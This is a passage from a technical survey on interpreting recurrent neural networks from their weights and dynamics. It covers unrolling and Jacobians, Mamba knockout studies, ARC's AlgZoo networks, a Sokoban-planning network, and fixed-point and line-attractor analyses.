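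The contrast with W is less impressive than it looks, because the order of hidden units is arbitrary and W need not line up with a map from inputs to outputs, however simple its structure. Another experiment by Sharma, Goodman and Akarca is more useful for studying timing. The network received signal and pure noise at alternate steps, and the routes whose length matched the signal steps showed the four groups clearly. The routes for the noise steps still showed the groups faintly because they run through the same W, even though the output may be insensitive to what arrives at those steps. Jacobians show which of the possible routes in the powers of W transmit a signal in a given run.

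*Discovering Mechanistic Models of Neural Activity* (2026) tries to recover the known circuit of a simulated zebrafish. It averages the one-step Jacobian over 11 states because the slopes of saturated units vanish at any single state. The average suits comparison with a fixed wiring diagram, but it discards the timing that unrolling was meant to reveal.

*Reverse engineering recurrent neural networks with Jacobian switching linear dynamical systems* (Smith, Linderman and Sussillo, 2021) lists accumulating errors among the main problems with using linearised dynamics in place of the real network. An effective connection over many steps is therefore a hypothesis to check by ablation.

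### Time-resolved circuit discovery

A method that does both appeared in *Time-Resolved Circuit Discovery in RNNs via Windowed Causal Interventions and Local Linearization* at a NeurIPS 2025 workshop, and then in *MechInterp for Recurrent Computation* at ICML 2026. It intervenes on units during limited windows of time to find which ones the task depends on. It also linearises the network along the path the hidden state takes, which gives the effective connections at each moment. This produces a sequence of circuits instead of one static diagram.

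The workshop paper tested the method on two synthetic tasks with known answers. The first used a ring attractor, a network whose units form a circle and store a direction as the position of a bump of activity. The method recovered the circuits that hold the bump still, move it around the circle and make it jump. In the second task, the network had to infer a state that it could observe only indirectly. The discovered circuits decoded that state as well as the whole network did, and they were robust to noise. The ICML paper reports high precision on synthetic tasks and more robust results than selecting units by correlation.

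A third network in the workshop paper is closer to a real analysis. It had to store a binary value and switch it on command, under rules that changed with a context signal. Each unit could either excite other units or inhibit them, but not both, a constraint known as Dale's law that most biological neurons follow. Recurrent excitation dominated the circuit that maintained the memory, and inhibitory units contributed during switching. When the context changed, the memory circuit stayed the same and a separate gating circuit reorganised. Averaging over the whole run would have mixed the memory and gating circuits together.

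The ICML paper next trained anatomically constrained recurrent networks on the Allen Institute's Visual Behavior dataset, which contains recordings from the visual cortex of mice that had learned to detect changes in a series of images. It then examined the units that represent VIP cells, a class of inhibitory neuron. The analysis recovered the VIP units' role in processing unexpected stimuli and found contributions, limited to particular times, that static analyses don't show. Further experiments suggested that the intrinsic timing of the VIP units drives the formation of prediction errors in the network.

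The synthetic results are stronger evidence for the method because the right answer was known. The VIP result agrees with a role that biologists already suspected, but intervening on a model only shows what the model depends on, and the mouse may work differently. The interventions also target units rather than weights, so to test a single weight, an analyst would still have to untie and ablate individual uses of the connections between the selected units.

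### Grouping the uses and testing the groups

Once each use has a measured effect on every test run, uses with similar effects across runs can go into one group. Lining the runs up by event first often helps. In the three-step memory network described earlier, a weight's effect on an item depended on the item's age, so grouping by clock time would mix uses with different effects whenever items arrived at different steps.

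Different groups can have the same role. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) kept a copying task fixed while varying how common the tokens were in a language model's training data. Discovery methods returned circuits with different structures that carried out the same computation. Before treating two groups as separate, an analyst should check whether the circuit found on one set of inputs also reproduces the behaviour on the other.

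The next test is to keep the uses that are important according to the account, replace the rest, and see whether the behaviour survives on sequences not used in the analysis. The last test is to try longer sequences. Many accounts will fail it, because an explanation of ten copies of a weight may not apply to the eleventh. Suppose a unit counts events by adding 0.1 for each one and can't exceed 1. In sequences of ten events, "the self-connection preserves the count so that the next event can add to it" is true at every step, but an eleventh event adds nothing. We could have predicted this from an account that described how the update depends on the unit's current value, and not just what happened at steps 1 to 10.

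### Linear recurrence

In a linear recurrent network with fixed weights, the eleventh copy poses no such problem. If the hidden state starts at zero and there are no constants, unrolling gives a closed formula for any length:

y_t = V U x_t + V W U x_{t-1} + V W² U x_{t-2} + … + V W^{t-1} U x_1

Each term is the contribution of one input and doesn't depend on the others. This simplicity is useful even when the layers after the recurrence are nonlinear. In *Visualizing Linear RNNs Through Unrolling*, Casco-Rodriguez, Burley and colleagues (2024) converted networks with linear recurrence into feed-forward ones so that they could draw the networks' decision boundaries with SplineCam, an existing tool that doesn't natively support recurrent networks.

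Mamba, a family of recurrent language models, is a partial exception to the fixed-weight rule. Its layers update a state by h_t = A_t h_{t-1} + B_t x_t and read it out by y_t = C_t h_t, but they compute A_t, B_t and C_t afresh from the current token, using shared weights. *LaTIM* (2025) unrolls this line by line. The state after one token is B_1 x_1, after two it is A_2 B_1 x_1 + B_2 x_2, and in general token s contributes to the output at step t with the factor

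M_{t,s} = C_t A_t A_{t-1} … A_{s+1} B_s

*The Hidden Attention of Mamba Models* (2024) pointed out that these factors form a matrix much like a transformer's attention matrix. A_t is diagonal, so each number in the state decays separately. A single token can clear most of the memory. For example, if a number keeps 0.9 of its value at two steps and 0.2 at the step between, 0.16 of it remains after three steps, compared with 0.73 if all three factors had been 0.9.

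Setting one entry of M to zero removes the direct contribution of one token to a later one. In *Mamba Knockout for Unraveling Factual Information Flow*, Endy, Grosbard and colleagues (2025) did this in nine neighbouring layers at a time, on 672 factual prompts such as "Beats Music is owned by". Blocking the path from the subject ("Beats Music") to the last token in the later middle layers clearly lowered the probability of the correct answer. They then sorted features by how slowly their state decays, which depends partly on a trained weight. Blocking only the slowest third had about the same effect as blocking all the features, while blocking the fastest third did almost nothing, so the trained weight helps predict a feature's role in this path.

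The choice of window also matters in these models. A nine-layer window covers 37.5% of the layers in the smallest model, which was damaged much more than the larger ones. When Endy and colleagues blocked the last token's path to itself in the final layers of a Mamba-1 model, the probability of the correct answer rose to nearly 1, and this result remains unexplained.

A zero in M also doesn't cut a token off completely. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024) found it hard to block a single path because Mamba mixes neighbouring tokens before the recurrence, so the next three positions also hold information about the token. Endy and colleagues reply that their simple version reproduces the patterns known from transformers. The drops in probability they measured show that the direct path matters, but can't show how much information passes through the neighbours. The blocked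 token also still helps set A_s, which controls how much of the earlier text the model remembers.

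## Two trained recurrent networks read from their weights

Unrolling a recurrent network gives a separate result for each use of a weight. Researchers have instead read the weights of two trained networks and described part of each network in a way that holds at every step. One network has 16 hidden units and was trained to find the second-largest number in a list. The other is far larger and plays a puzzle game.

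The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that tries to predict neural networks' behaviour from their weights, released the first in January 2026. ARC's *AlgZoo* works through three networks of increasing size, all with ReLU units and no constants:

| Hidden units | Numbers in the list | Parameters | Accuracy | ARC's own verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 10 | about 99.99% | Fully understood |
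| 4 | 3 | 32 | 98.5% | More or less understood |
| 16 | 10 | 432 | 95.3% | Partly understood |

### Estimating accuracy without running the network

For ARC, explaining a network means estimating its accuracy by deduction from its weights. Such an estimate can be very crude. For example, someone who knows only that the largest of the three networks chooses among ten positions could estimate its accuracy at 10%.

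The baseline is sampling, which runs the network on random lists and counts the errors. One run of the largest network takes about 2,900 multiplications, so a thousand random lists take about 2.9 million, and the estimate is typically off by about 0.7 percentage points. A deduction from the weights competes with sampling if it is at least as accurate for the same amount of computation. Since one estimate could be close by luck, ARC averages the squared error over many versions of the network, which it makes by adding noise to the weights.

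### Six linear regions

In the 10-parameter network, ARC first rescales the two units so that their input weights are +1 and −1, which doesn't change what the network computes. The recurrent matrix then has the form

W = [[−p, q], [r, −s]]

where p and s lie between 0 and 1, and q and r are at least 1.

Suppose the first number, x_1, is positive. After one step unit 1 holds x_1 and unit 2 holds zero. At the second step unit 1 receives x_2 − p x_1, so it is on if x_2 is greater than p x_1. Unit 2 receives r x_1 − x_2, so it is on if x_2 is less than r x_1. Since p is at most 1 and r is at least 1, there are three possibilities. Only unit 1 is on if x_2 is at least r x_1, only unit 2 is on if x_2 is at most p x_1, and both are on in the wedge between, around the line x_1 = x_2. A negative x_1 gives three more regions of the same kind, so there are six altogether.

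Inside each region the network is linear. Let D be the score for position 2 minus the score for position 1. D should be positive when x_1 is larger, because x_2 is then the second-largest. In every region D = a_1 x_1 − a_2 x_2, with both coefficients positive. In the four outer regions, the correct coefficient is the larger one, so D has the right sign. Errors are possible only in the two wedges around the diagonal, where the coefficients would have to be exactly equal to rule them out. Training made them equal to within about 1 part in 2,048.

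The network's boundary between its two answers is therefore tilted away from the correct line by about 1/4,096 of a radian in each wedge. The inputs come from a normal distribution that is the same in every direction in the plane, so the error rate is the sum of the two tilt angles divided by the full circle. This gives 1 in 2π × 2,048, or about 1 in 13,000, which is very close to the measured rate. Sampling would need tens of thousands of runs to estimate the rate as well. The analysis also shows that the network would make no errors if p, q, r and s were all 1 and the output weights were ±1.

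ARC also applies a stricter test called surprise accounting, which counts, in bits, how much the explanation relied on facts that could have turned out otherwise. Checking the signs of the ten parameters and the sizes of four of them adds 14 bits. Comparing coefficients in the outer regions adds 4, and finding them equal to within 1 part in 2,048 in two wedges adds 22. ARC's criterion for full understanding is that the total matches the amount of selection that training had to do to find the network, and the total of 40 bits plausibly does.

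However, this network hardly tests whether anyone can interpret shared weights. The hidden state starts at zero, so each recurrent weight affects the computation at only one step. In the 32-parameter network, each recurrent weight affects it at two steps, and in the largest network at nine.

### Why listing regions stops working

The number of linear regions grows exponentially with depth, which in an unrolled network is the number of steps, so checking the regions one by one soon stops being an explanation. At 32 bits per parameter, the largest network's weights take up 13,824 bits. An analysis that uses at least one bit per region is longer than the weights themselves once there are 13,825 regions. It also takes more computation than sampling long before the number of regions becomes astronomical.

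ARC reduced the work for the 32-parameter network by using approximate symmetries. The error-free two-unit network illustrates the idea with an exact symmetry. Reversing the signs of both inputs swaps the values of the two units and reverses the output, so an analyst needs to check only three of the six regions. In a trained network such symmetries hold only roughly, so using them saves computation but introduces some error. ARC produced two estimates that use different symmetries and different amounts of computation. They roughly match the efficiency of sampling, and the analysis led to a hand-built network with 99.99% accuracy. ARC is less sure that this counts as full understanding.

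### A running maximum, proved by induction

With 16 units and ten steps, ARC looked for units with a recognisable meaning instead. After rescaling, neurons 2 and 4 (ARC numbers its hidden units from 0) receive almost nothing from the other 14. Their updates are approximately

neuron 2 = ReLU(neuron 2 + neuron 4)

neuron 4 = ReLU(x_t − neuron 2 − neuron 4)

where the values on the right come from the previous step. Let M_t be the largest of zero and the first t numbers. After t steps, neuron 2 holds M_{t-1}, the maximum up to the previous step, and neuron 4 holds M_t − M_{t-1}, the amount by which the latest number raised it.

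The proof is by induction. After step 1, neuron 2 holds zero and neuron 4 holds x_1 if that is positive and zero otherwise, as the formulas require. Now suppose the formulas hold after step t. The two neurons then add up to M_t. At the next step neuron 2 receives this sum, so it holds M_t. Neuron 4 receives x_{t+1} − M_t, which ReLU sets to zero unless the new number exceeds the old maximum, so it holds M_{t+1} − M_t. The formulas therefore hold after step t+1.

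| Step | Input | Neuron 2 | Neuron 4 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 1.3 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1.3 |
| 4 | 0.9 | 1.3 | 0 | 1.3 |

The weight from neuron 4 to neuron 2 multiplies 0.5 at step 2, zero at step 3 and 0.8 at step 4, but at every step it adds the latest increase to the stored maximum. It would do the same for an eleventh number. This is the kind of invariant that gives a line in a program loop the same meaning on every pass, though here it came from training rather than from a programmer.

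The roles of three more neurons follow from these two. Neuron 7 receives the running maximum minus the new number, so it measures how far the new number falls short of the maximum. Neuron 6 receives only neuron 2, which lags a step behind, so it makes the same comparison but leaves out the previous number. Neuron 1 receives neurons 2, 4 and 6 with weight +1, and neuron 7 and the new number with weight −1. Neurons 2 and 4 supply the running maximum, and the difference between neurons 6 and 7 changes it to the maximum of the list without the number two places before the new one. Neuron 1 therefore compares the new number with that maximum.

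These "leave-one-out" maxima are useful for the task because leaving a number out lowers the maximum only if that number was the largest, and the new maximum is then the second-largest. ARC built a network by hand that computes all ten maxima with 22 hidden units. It is 99% accurate, better than the trained network.

### What resisted

Most of the other 11 neurons have strong connections to many units. An induction needs a group of units whose next values depend only on things the analyst has already described, and ARC found no other group like that. It also couldn't match most of the trained neurons to neurons in its hand-built network.

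The formulas are approximate as well, and their errors add up. If neuron 2's connection to itself were 0.98 instead of 1, a maximum that entered neuron 2 at step 2 would shrink to 85% of its value by step 10. Errors also pass from neurons 2 and 4 to the neurons that depend on them, and ARC's analysis doesn't track these errors. This matters for a network that is wrong on 4.7% of lists, since its deviations from the formulas may cause the mistakes.

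By ARC's standard, the network remains unexplained because nobody has turned the formulas into a good estimate of its accuracy. The analysis correctly describes what five neurons hold, but the output also depends on 11 neurons that the analysis leaves out, so the weights' roles are only partly known. One reader who experimented with the network reported in the comments that almost every ablation sharply reduced its accuracy.

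Other comments contain partial analyses. One describes neurons 1, 6, 7 and 8 as weighted sums of the largest and second-largest numbers so far, with coefficients that depend on how long ago the largest arrived. This fits their activity closely (R² = 0.992, though nearer 0.95 for some subsets), but the commenter had only partly worked out how the weights produce it and hadn't studied ten of the other neurons. Keane, whose method of masking W by the active units came up earlier, found that the hidden state moves along a spiral and that the output weights convert its angle into a position in the list. A correction about a quarter as large separates lists where the largest number comes first from lists where the second-largest does. Much of this comes from watching the network run. Someone replied asking Keane to deduce the same regularities from the weights and use them to estimate accuracy,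 which would meet ARC's standard.

ARC has since made progress on simpler networks. Its *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (2026) describes a method that passes an approximate distribution of activations from layer to layer without running the network on any input. On feed-forward networks with random weights and four hidden layers of 256 units, the method sometimes matched the accuracy of sampling with less than a hundredth of the computation. It starts by treating activations as normally distributed and tracks the simplest departures from that. More complicated departures can matter much more in trained networks than in random ones, so the method would need a way to find them. ARC's *Competing with sampling* reports progress on trained networks, but only on those with two layers.

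Depth is a further difficulty. In 2026, ARC ran a public contest to estimate the average outputs of random networks with 32 layers of 256 units. In *predicting a network without running*, the entrant jamesrahenry reports that formulas alone lost to methods that relied on sampling, and that formulas cope with more layers when the layers are wider. AlgZoo's 432-parameter network is only 16 units wide, and unrolling it gives ten layers that share one matrix, whereas the random networks have independent weights in every layer. The results on random networks therefore don't show that the problem is nearly solved for recurrent ones. In *Returning to ARC* (August 2026), ARC's executive director gave the organisation about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. Those goals include finding explanations of trained networks automatically.

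### A network that stores its plans on a grid

In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto targets in a small maze but can't pull them. A wrong push can make the level unsolvable, so good players have to plan. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, found that a recurrent network trained on the game holds a plan that predicts its moves about 50 steps ahead. They extracted the plan with probes, small classifiers trained on a network's activations. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, then found the plan in individual parts of the hidden state and traced how the weights build it.

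The network has three recurrent layers and runs through them three times before each move. Each layer's hidden state has 32 channels, each a grid with one number for every square of the maze. The weights between channels form kernels, three-by-three patterns that the network applies at every square. On the 10 × 10 grids used in training, the network therefore uses each kernel weight about 300 times per move, or 15,000 times in a game of 50 moves.

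Taufeeque and colleagues classed 59 of the 96 channels as path channels. Twenty of these stand for pushing a box in a particular direction, ten for moving the player, and 29 combine several directions. A high value in a "box right" channel at some square means a box on that square will go right. Most of the remaining channels mark objects such as targets, pick out the next move, or have no clear meaning.

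When two boxes have to cross the same square in different directions, the network holds the earlier push in a short-term channel and the later one in a long-term channel, which covers moves about 10 to 50 steps ahead. The short-term channel for the first direction blocks the short-term channel for the second until the first push is over. The later push then moves into its own short-term channel.

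### How the same kernels extend and prune a plan

Weights from the input start short pieces of path next to boxes and targets, and extension kernels then lengthen them. In a "box right" channel, one kernel passes activation from each square to the square on its right, which extends a path forwards from a box. Another passes activation to the left, which extends a path backwards from a target. Kernels that connect channels for different directions allow turns, but they are weaker, so paths tend to continue straight. Other weights send negative values to walls and targets so that the path doesn't run through them.

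The extension kernels also remove bad paths. If a path runs into a wall, the negative value there spreads back along the path through the same kernels, weakening the plan square by square until an alternative can replace it. A positive weight extends a path when it passes on a positive value and prunes one when it passes on a negative value. In both cases the weight copies a square's value to its neighbour, although the effects on the plan alone would suggest two opposite roles.

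Finally, kernels between short-term channels for different directions make those channels suppress one another at the same square, so only the strongest direction stays active. On a level with two equally good paths, the network normally settled on one within two moves. When Taufeeque and colleagues set the kernels between the "down" and "right" channels to zero, both paths stayed active.

### What the interventions found

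To test the labels, Taufeeque and colleagues erased what a group of channels had carried over from the previous step and let the network recompute their values from the current observation. Erasing the 59 path channels lowered the share of levels solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37 channels. Erasing a random set of 37 path channels still lowered it by 41.3%, so the number of channels doesn't fully explain the difference. In another test, they edited the channels to make the player take a different move. Editing the box channels worked 86.3% of the time and editing the player channels 53.2%, compared with 82.5% and 20.7% for the corresponding probes. They say the figure for the player channels is low because these channels matter only when the player isn't pushing a box.

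Taufeeque and colleagues tested pruning by making the negative values at obstacles positive. In one level, the network then planned a path through a wall. Across 512 levels, the change stopped the neighbouring part of the plan from fading in 85.1% of cases for long-term channels but only 48.9% for short-term ones. Negative values in short-term channels also come from competition between directions, which could explain the lower figure, but they didn't repeat the test without those cases.

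A further test examined the network's tendency to select short paths. The researchers started the hidden state with two partly built plans, one 13 squares long and one 7, each two squares short of the target. The network selected the longer plan. When the longer plan had three squares left and the shorter had two, it selected the shorter. The network seems to select whichever path connects first, which in ordinary play is usually the shorter one. This tendency comes from repeating the extension step, so no single weight stores it.

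Reading the kernels also led to a change that helped the network on larger levels. It had learned on 10 × 10 grids, and on much larger ones its plans fade before they reach the target. Suppose each use of a kernel passes on 0.8 of a square's value, so that only 0.11 is left ten squares away. Strengthening the kernel by a factor of 1.2 raises the 0.8 to 0.96 and leaves 0.66 at that distance, while a factor of 1.4 raises it to 1.12 and the signal triples. The real network behaved similarly. When Taufeeque and colleagues multiplied its recurrent kernels by 1.2, it solved zigzag levels up to 25 × 25, where it had previously failed above 15 × 15. With a factor of 1.4, the plan on a 40 × 40 level got stuck in a loop and other activations became chaotic. (According to the paper's main text, the network solved a level of that size with a factor of 1.4, but according to the detailed account in the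 appendix, the factor was 1.2.) The change kept all the copies equal, so the result was still a true recurrent network.

Four more networks, trained from different random starting points, developed similar path channels and extension kernels, and most of them showed the same competition between directions. But much is still unexplained. Twenty-one channels in the main network have no label. The network sometimes pushes one box, switches to a second and returns to the first, and the account doesn't cover when or why. Moving the player by one square or slightly changing an obstacle can also alter the chosen plan for no apparent reason. The published kernel patterns are averages over many kernels, and individual kernels are often shifted or have extra squares. By ARC's standard, the main network is unexplained too, since nobody has estimated from the weights how many levels it solves.

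### What made a step-independent reading possible

In both networks, each readable unit holds the same kind of quantity at every step. Neuron 2 always holds a maximum, and a path channel always holds planned pushes in one direction. When the status of a piece of information changes, it moves to another unit. A new maximum enters neuron 4 and passes to neuron 2 at the next step, and a later push stays in a long-term channel until the short-term one is free. In the three-step memory network described earlier, by contrast, stored items rotated within the same two units, so the meaning of a unit's value depended on an item's age.

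The connections also had to be limited. ARC could prove its formulas because neurons 2 and 4 receive almost nothing from outside the pair. In the Sokoban network, a kernel reaches only neighbouring squares and works the same way at every square, so an analyst can study one small pattern and apply the result to the whole grid. The architecture imposes this regularity, whereas AlgZoo's recurrent matrix has no such constraint. The regularity probably helped training find a plan format that works at every square.

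For idealised weights, ARC's formulas hold on every list of any length, but they cover only five neurons and don't explain the final answer. The Sokoban account explains much more of the behaviour, and interventions support it, but it relies on averaged kernels and on labels that people assigned by inspection. Both readings become less accurate over many steps, because the effect of a kernel that passes on slightly too little, or of a self-connection slightly below 1, accumulates with every use.

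Neither kind of reading has worked on AlgZoo's densely connected neurons. Keane's spiral suggests that the meaningful quantities there may be directions in the hidden state, such as an angle that many neurons encode together. If so, no single neuron will have a simple formula.

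## Finding fixed points and linearising around them

When no single unit has a readable meaning, an analyst can study how the update moves the hidden state as a whole. This analysis usually starts with the fixed points, the states that the update leaves unchanged when the input is constant. Near a fixed point, a nonlinear network behaves almost like a linear one, which transforms a small disturbance the same way at every step. *Opening the Black Box* (Sussillo and Barak, 2013) introduced the standard method, which finds fixed points by numerical optimisation, and applied it to three trained networks.

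### One weight and three fixed points

A network with a single hidden unit might have the update h' = tanh(2h), where h' is the next state and 2 is the recurrent weight. Its fixed points are the three solutions of h = tanh(2h), which are 0 and about ±0.96. With only one unit, the Jacobian is a single number, the local gain, which equals the weight times the slope of tanh.

| Fixed point | Slope of tanh | Gain | Disturbance of 0.01 after three steps |
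|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 0.08 |
| ±0.96 | 0.08 | 0.17 | 0.00005 |

The same weight drives the state away from zero and holds it at 0.96 or −0.96. A state that starts at 0.01 roughly doubles for the first few steps and reaches 0.956 after ten. The points at 0.96 and −0.96 are attractors, meaning that nearby states move towards them. Zero is unstable and separates the states that end up at the positive attractor from those that end up at the negative one, so the unit can store one bit.

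Running this network until it settles finds the two ends but not zero. Sussillo and Barak instead minimise a function that measures how far the state moves:

q(h) = ½ |F(h) − h|²

Here F is the update with the input held constant. Their own networks run in continuous time; *The Forward-Backward Disconnect* (2026) gives this version for networks that work in steps. q is zero at every fixed point, whether or not the point is stable. From a start at 0.3, the one-unit network moves to 0.54 and then towards 0.96, but an optimiser that lowers q finds the fixed point at zero. In larger networks, lowering q can find saddles, which are stable in some directions and unstable in others. Running a network forwards or backwards in time generally misses them.

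### Choosing the input, the starting states and the threshold

A fixed point for one input is generally not a fixed point for another, so the analyst first has to choose a constant input. Sussillo and Barak used zero for a memory network whose inputs were brief pulses, because they wanted to know what it did between pulses. For a network that received a steady signal throughout each run, they kept the signal on. *Association-sensory spatiotemporal hierarchy and functional gradient-regularised recurrent neural network* (2025) likewise keeps a fixation signal on, because the network receives one while it holds a stimulus in memory.

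Because q can have many minima, the optimiser has to run from many starting states. These normally come from recordings of the network doing its task, since a fixed point far from any state it visits may play no part in the computation. The 2025 study sampled 1,000 states from each of two memory periods. *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks* (2026) used six starting states for each rhythm its network produced, one based on the average activity and five slightly perturbed copies. Starting states this similar may find the fixed point nearest to the average, but they can't rule out others.

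The results then need filtering. By default, the software package canns keeps points with q below 10⁻⁸, merges those within 0.001 of each other and drops distant outliers. Thresholds aren't directly comparable between papers, because some define q as the squared movement and others divide that by the number of units. With the division, a q of 10⁻⁸ means that a typical unit moves by 0.0001 per step. This is negligible over 100 steps, but over 1,000 steps in the same direction it adds up to 0.1.

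An analyst can find the fixed points of a ReLU network exactly. The update is linear for each pattern of active units, so the analyst can solve a linear equation for the fixed point and check that the solution produces the same pattern. *Detecting Invariant Manifolds in ReLU-Based RNNs* (Eisenmann, Brändle and colleagues, 2025) builds on an existing algorithm that finds fixed points and repeating cycles without trying every pattern. The new algorithm then traces the surface that separates states heading for different attractors. It assumes that every state has only one possible predecessor, which isn't true of networks like AlgZoo's, where ReLU sends many different states to zero.

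### Slow points

The optimiser sometimes stops where q is small but not zero. Such a slow point can matter as much as a true fixed point. Suppose the one-unit network also receives a constant input x, so that h' = tanh(2h + x). When x is between about −0.53 and 0.53, there are three fixed points. At x = 0.55, the lower two have merged and disappeared, but near −0.72 the state still moves by only 0.009 per step. A unit that starts at −0.96 takes 26 steps to cross zero, compared with three when x = 1, so it would still have the correct sign at the end of a ten-step task.

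Sussillo and Barak point out that few realistic tasks require unlimited memory, so a trained network may not need exact fixed points. They trained a network with 100 units to output the average of the last two pulses it had received, which requires storing two numbers. The network stored them as a position on a two-dimensional sheet of slow points, with only two exact fixed points. Simulations lasting 1,000 seconds showed the state drifting along the sheet, but a typical trial took about 30 seconds.

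Linearisation is less reliable at a slow point. In the one-unit example, the gain at the slow point is 1, so the linear model predicts a steady drift that reaches zero after about 83 steps. The real unit reaches zero in 16 because it speeds up as it moves away from the slow point.

### Eigenvalues and memory length

At each fixed or slow point, the analyst computes the Jacobian and its eigenvectors. Each eigenvector is a mode, a pattern of activity that one step multiplies by the corresponding eigenvalue λ. A mode fades if the size of λ is below 1 and grows if it is above 1, and a complex pair of eigenvalues means that the activity rotates. (In continuous-time networks the boundary between fading and growing is a real part of zero, so the eigenvalues of the two kinds of network aren't interchangeable.)

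The formula

τ = |1 / ln|λ||

converts an eigenvalue into a memory length, the number of steps in which a fading disturbance shrinks to 37% of its size. An eigenvalue of 0.5 gives 1.4 steps, 0.9 gives 9.5 and 0.99 gives about 100. Close to 1 the formula is very sensitive. Raising λ from 0.99 to 0.995 doubles the memory length, and 0.999 gives 1,000 steps, so a small error in the eigenvalue can produce a large error in the estimated memory.

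Each eigenvalue has a left and a right eigenvector. The right one is the direction in which the network stores what the mode retains, and the left one determines how much of an input enters the mode. Consider the Jacobian

J = [[1, 0.5], [0, 0.5]]

The network's eigenvalue of 1 has the right eigenvector (1, 0) and the left eigenvector (1, 1). An input of 1 to unit 2 creates the disturbance (0, 1), which becomes (0.5, 0.5), then (0.75, 0.25), and approaches (1, 0). The left eigenvector's product with an input gives the amount that ends up in the lasting mode. For (0, 1) the product is 1, so the network retains the whole input, and for (1, −1) it is 0, so the network forgets the input. Reading only the right eigenvector, whose second entry is 0, would miss unit 2's role in memory.

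The last step is to compare the linear prediction with the real trajectory, which shows how far from the fixed point the analyst can trust the modes. Near zero, the linear model of the one-unit network doubles the state at each step. From a start at 0.1 it predicts 0.2, close to the true value of 0.197, but from 0.5 it predicts 1.0 when the true value is 0.76.

### A three-bit memory

Sussillo and Barak trained a network with 1,000 units to store three bits. Each of three inputs occasionally sent a pulse of +1 or −1, and the matching output had to hold the sign of the latest pulse while ignoring the other two inputs. Starting from 600 states, the optimiser found 26 fixed points. Eight were attractors, one for each combination of the three bits. Sixteen were saddles with one unstable direction. The other two had four unstable directions and no obvious function.

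The saddles lay between memories that differed in one bit. To test whether the network used them, the researchers chose a transition between two such memories and varied the size of the input pulse from 0 to 1. Larger pulses brought the state closer to a saddle, until it passed over to the other memory. The one-unit network has the same arrangement, with zero separating its two stored values, but here nobody designed it. Some pairs of memories had more than one saddle between them.

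Fixed points can also be informative when the state stays far from them. Another network, with 200 units, had to produce a sine wave at one of 51 frequencies, depending on a constant input. For each frequency, the state followed a loop around a fixed point that had one pair of unstable modes. The rotation speed of these modes closely matched the required frequency. On every loop, the linear term was at least twice as large as the next correction, which explains why the linear model worked so far from the fixed point.

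### A line attractor for sentiment

Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019), in *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics*, applied the method to networks that classify reviews as positive or negative. They trained standard recurrent networks and three gated architectures (LSTMs, GRUs and the simpler UGRNN) on data from Yelp (500,000 reviews), IMDB (50,000) and the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (11,855 sentences). They found about 500 approximate fixed points for each architecture, using zero input and a threshold of 10⁻⁸.

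The fixed points lay along a nearly straight curve. Positive words pushed the state towards one end and negative words towards the other, while neutral words barely moved it. The state's position on the line is therefore a running score, and the readout responds to movement along it. Researchers call such a line of fixed points a line attractor. In the LSTM trained on Yelp, the slowest mode had a memory length of around 1,000 words, while the average review was about 175 words long. The next two modes had memory lengths of about 100 words, and the rest faded faster.

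Both eigenvectors of the slowest mode matched this account. The left one separated positive from negative words, and the right one pointed along the line. The same mechanism appeared in nearly every combination of architecture and dataset, although the standard network trained on Yelp also had an unstable oscillation. One score is not enough for more than two classes. *Interpretability of the Intent Detection Problem* (2026) describes the general pattern, in which N classes need N − 1 dimensions, so three classes give a triangle instead of a line.

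A linear model around the nearest fixed point predicted the LSTM's next state with an error of about 10%. When Maheswaranathan and colleagues ran the linear model for many steps, the errors accumulated and the model classified reviews much worse than the LSTM. A linear network trained directly on the task was only about 3% worse, so the task is nearly linear. The fixed points explain the trained network's main strategy, but its linearisation can't replace it.

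Adding up scores also ignores word order. On Yelp, the best recurrent network beat a simple word-counting classifier by 2.5 percentage points, and that extra accuracy has to come from something other than the line. The network led by 0.5 points on the Stanford data, and the word counter was slightly better on IMDB.

### Computation away from the fixed points

Maheswaranathan and Sussillo (2020), in *How recurrent networks implement contextual processing in sentiment analysis*, looked for the missing part in a GRU trained on Yelp reviews. Shuffling the words of each review lowered the network's accuracy by about 4%, close to that of the word counter. They found that words like "not" and "extremely" push the state off the line. The state returns over the next 5 to 10 steps, and until it does, the network responds differently to incoming words. After "not", positive words count for less and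 negative words push the score upwards.

The two main directions of the network's activity show the line clearly but don't contain these excursions. To find them, Maheswaranathan and Sussillo computed how strongly the state responds to each possible next word. They compared this response on the line with the response just after each of the 10,000 most common words, and looked for the words that changed it most. A plane captured 96% of the variation in the resulting states, with negations on one side and intensifiers on the other. Extending word-counting models to include such effects recovered more than 90% of the network's advantage over them.

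An analysis of only the slowest mode at the fixed points would have missed all this, because the effect of "not" ends before the state settles. A good precaution is to linearise at states the network passes through, and to examine the response to inputs as well as the recurrent Jacobian.

### Inputs that move the fixed points

If the input takes only a few values, an analyst can find the fixed points for each value. In *On the Dynamics of Learning Time-Aware Behavior with RNNs*, DelMastro, Arora and colleagues (2023) trained 32-unit networks on sequences of two symbols. The correct response to one symbol depended on whether it arrived in the first or second half of a ten-step "day", but the input did not include the time. Each symbol had its own fixed point. Early in training, both fixed points were stable, and the networks did little better than chance when the time of day mattered.

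As training continued, the magnitude of the largest eigenvalue at these fixed points grew past 1. The fixed points became unstable, and a cycle of about ten steps formed around each, which allowed the network to keep time. Across 15 runs, accuracy on the time-dependent symbol passed 75% at about the time the eigenvalue crossed 1. An eigenvalue above 1 doesn't guarantee a cycle, so DelMastro and colleagues confirmed by simulation that the cycles existed.

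A continuously changing input is harder to handle, because the state may never reach the fixed point it is heading for. *Riding the Fixed-Point Curve* (Hannagan, 2026) measured this in the Continuous Thought Machine, a recurrent image classifier with 4,096 units that runs 50 internal steps per image. At every step, the model selects parts of the image to use and updates a separate memory of which units have been active together. Its prediction comes from this memory.

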